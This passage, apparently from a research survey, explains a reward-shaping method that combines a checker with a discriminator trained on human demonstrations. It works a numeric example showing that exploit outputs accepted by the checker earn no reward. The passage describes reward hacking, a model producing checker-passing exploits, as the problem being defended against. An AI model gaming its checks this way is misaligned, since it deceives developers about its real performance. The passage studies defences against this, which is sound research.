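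A method needs information beyond the proxy reward and the base probabilities to treat a rare good answer differently from a rare exploit. Expert labels can provide it, and so could a second reward model, as in *GARDO*. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses human demonstrations and trains a discriminator to distinguish them from the model's outputs. An output earns a reward only if it passes the checker and resembles the demonstrations. The expected reward is the pass rate multiplied by a measure of how closely the features of the model's outputs match those of the demonstrations.

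With an ideal discriminator, the bounded version gives each accepted output a reward of h/(h + π), where h is how often its features appear in the demonstrations and π is how often they appear in the model's outputs. Suppose people give answers A and B half the time each and never give D, while the model produces A 90% of the time, B 5% and D 5%. A then earns 0.36, B earns 0.91 and D earns nothing, even if the checker accepts it. This pushes the model towards variety and away from exploits such as D. However, the developer must collect demonstrations, and a correct answer whose features appear in none of them would also earn nothing.
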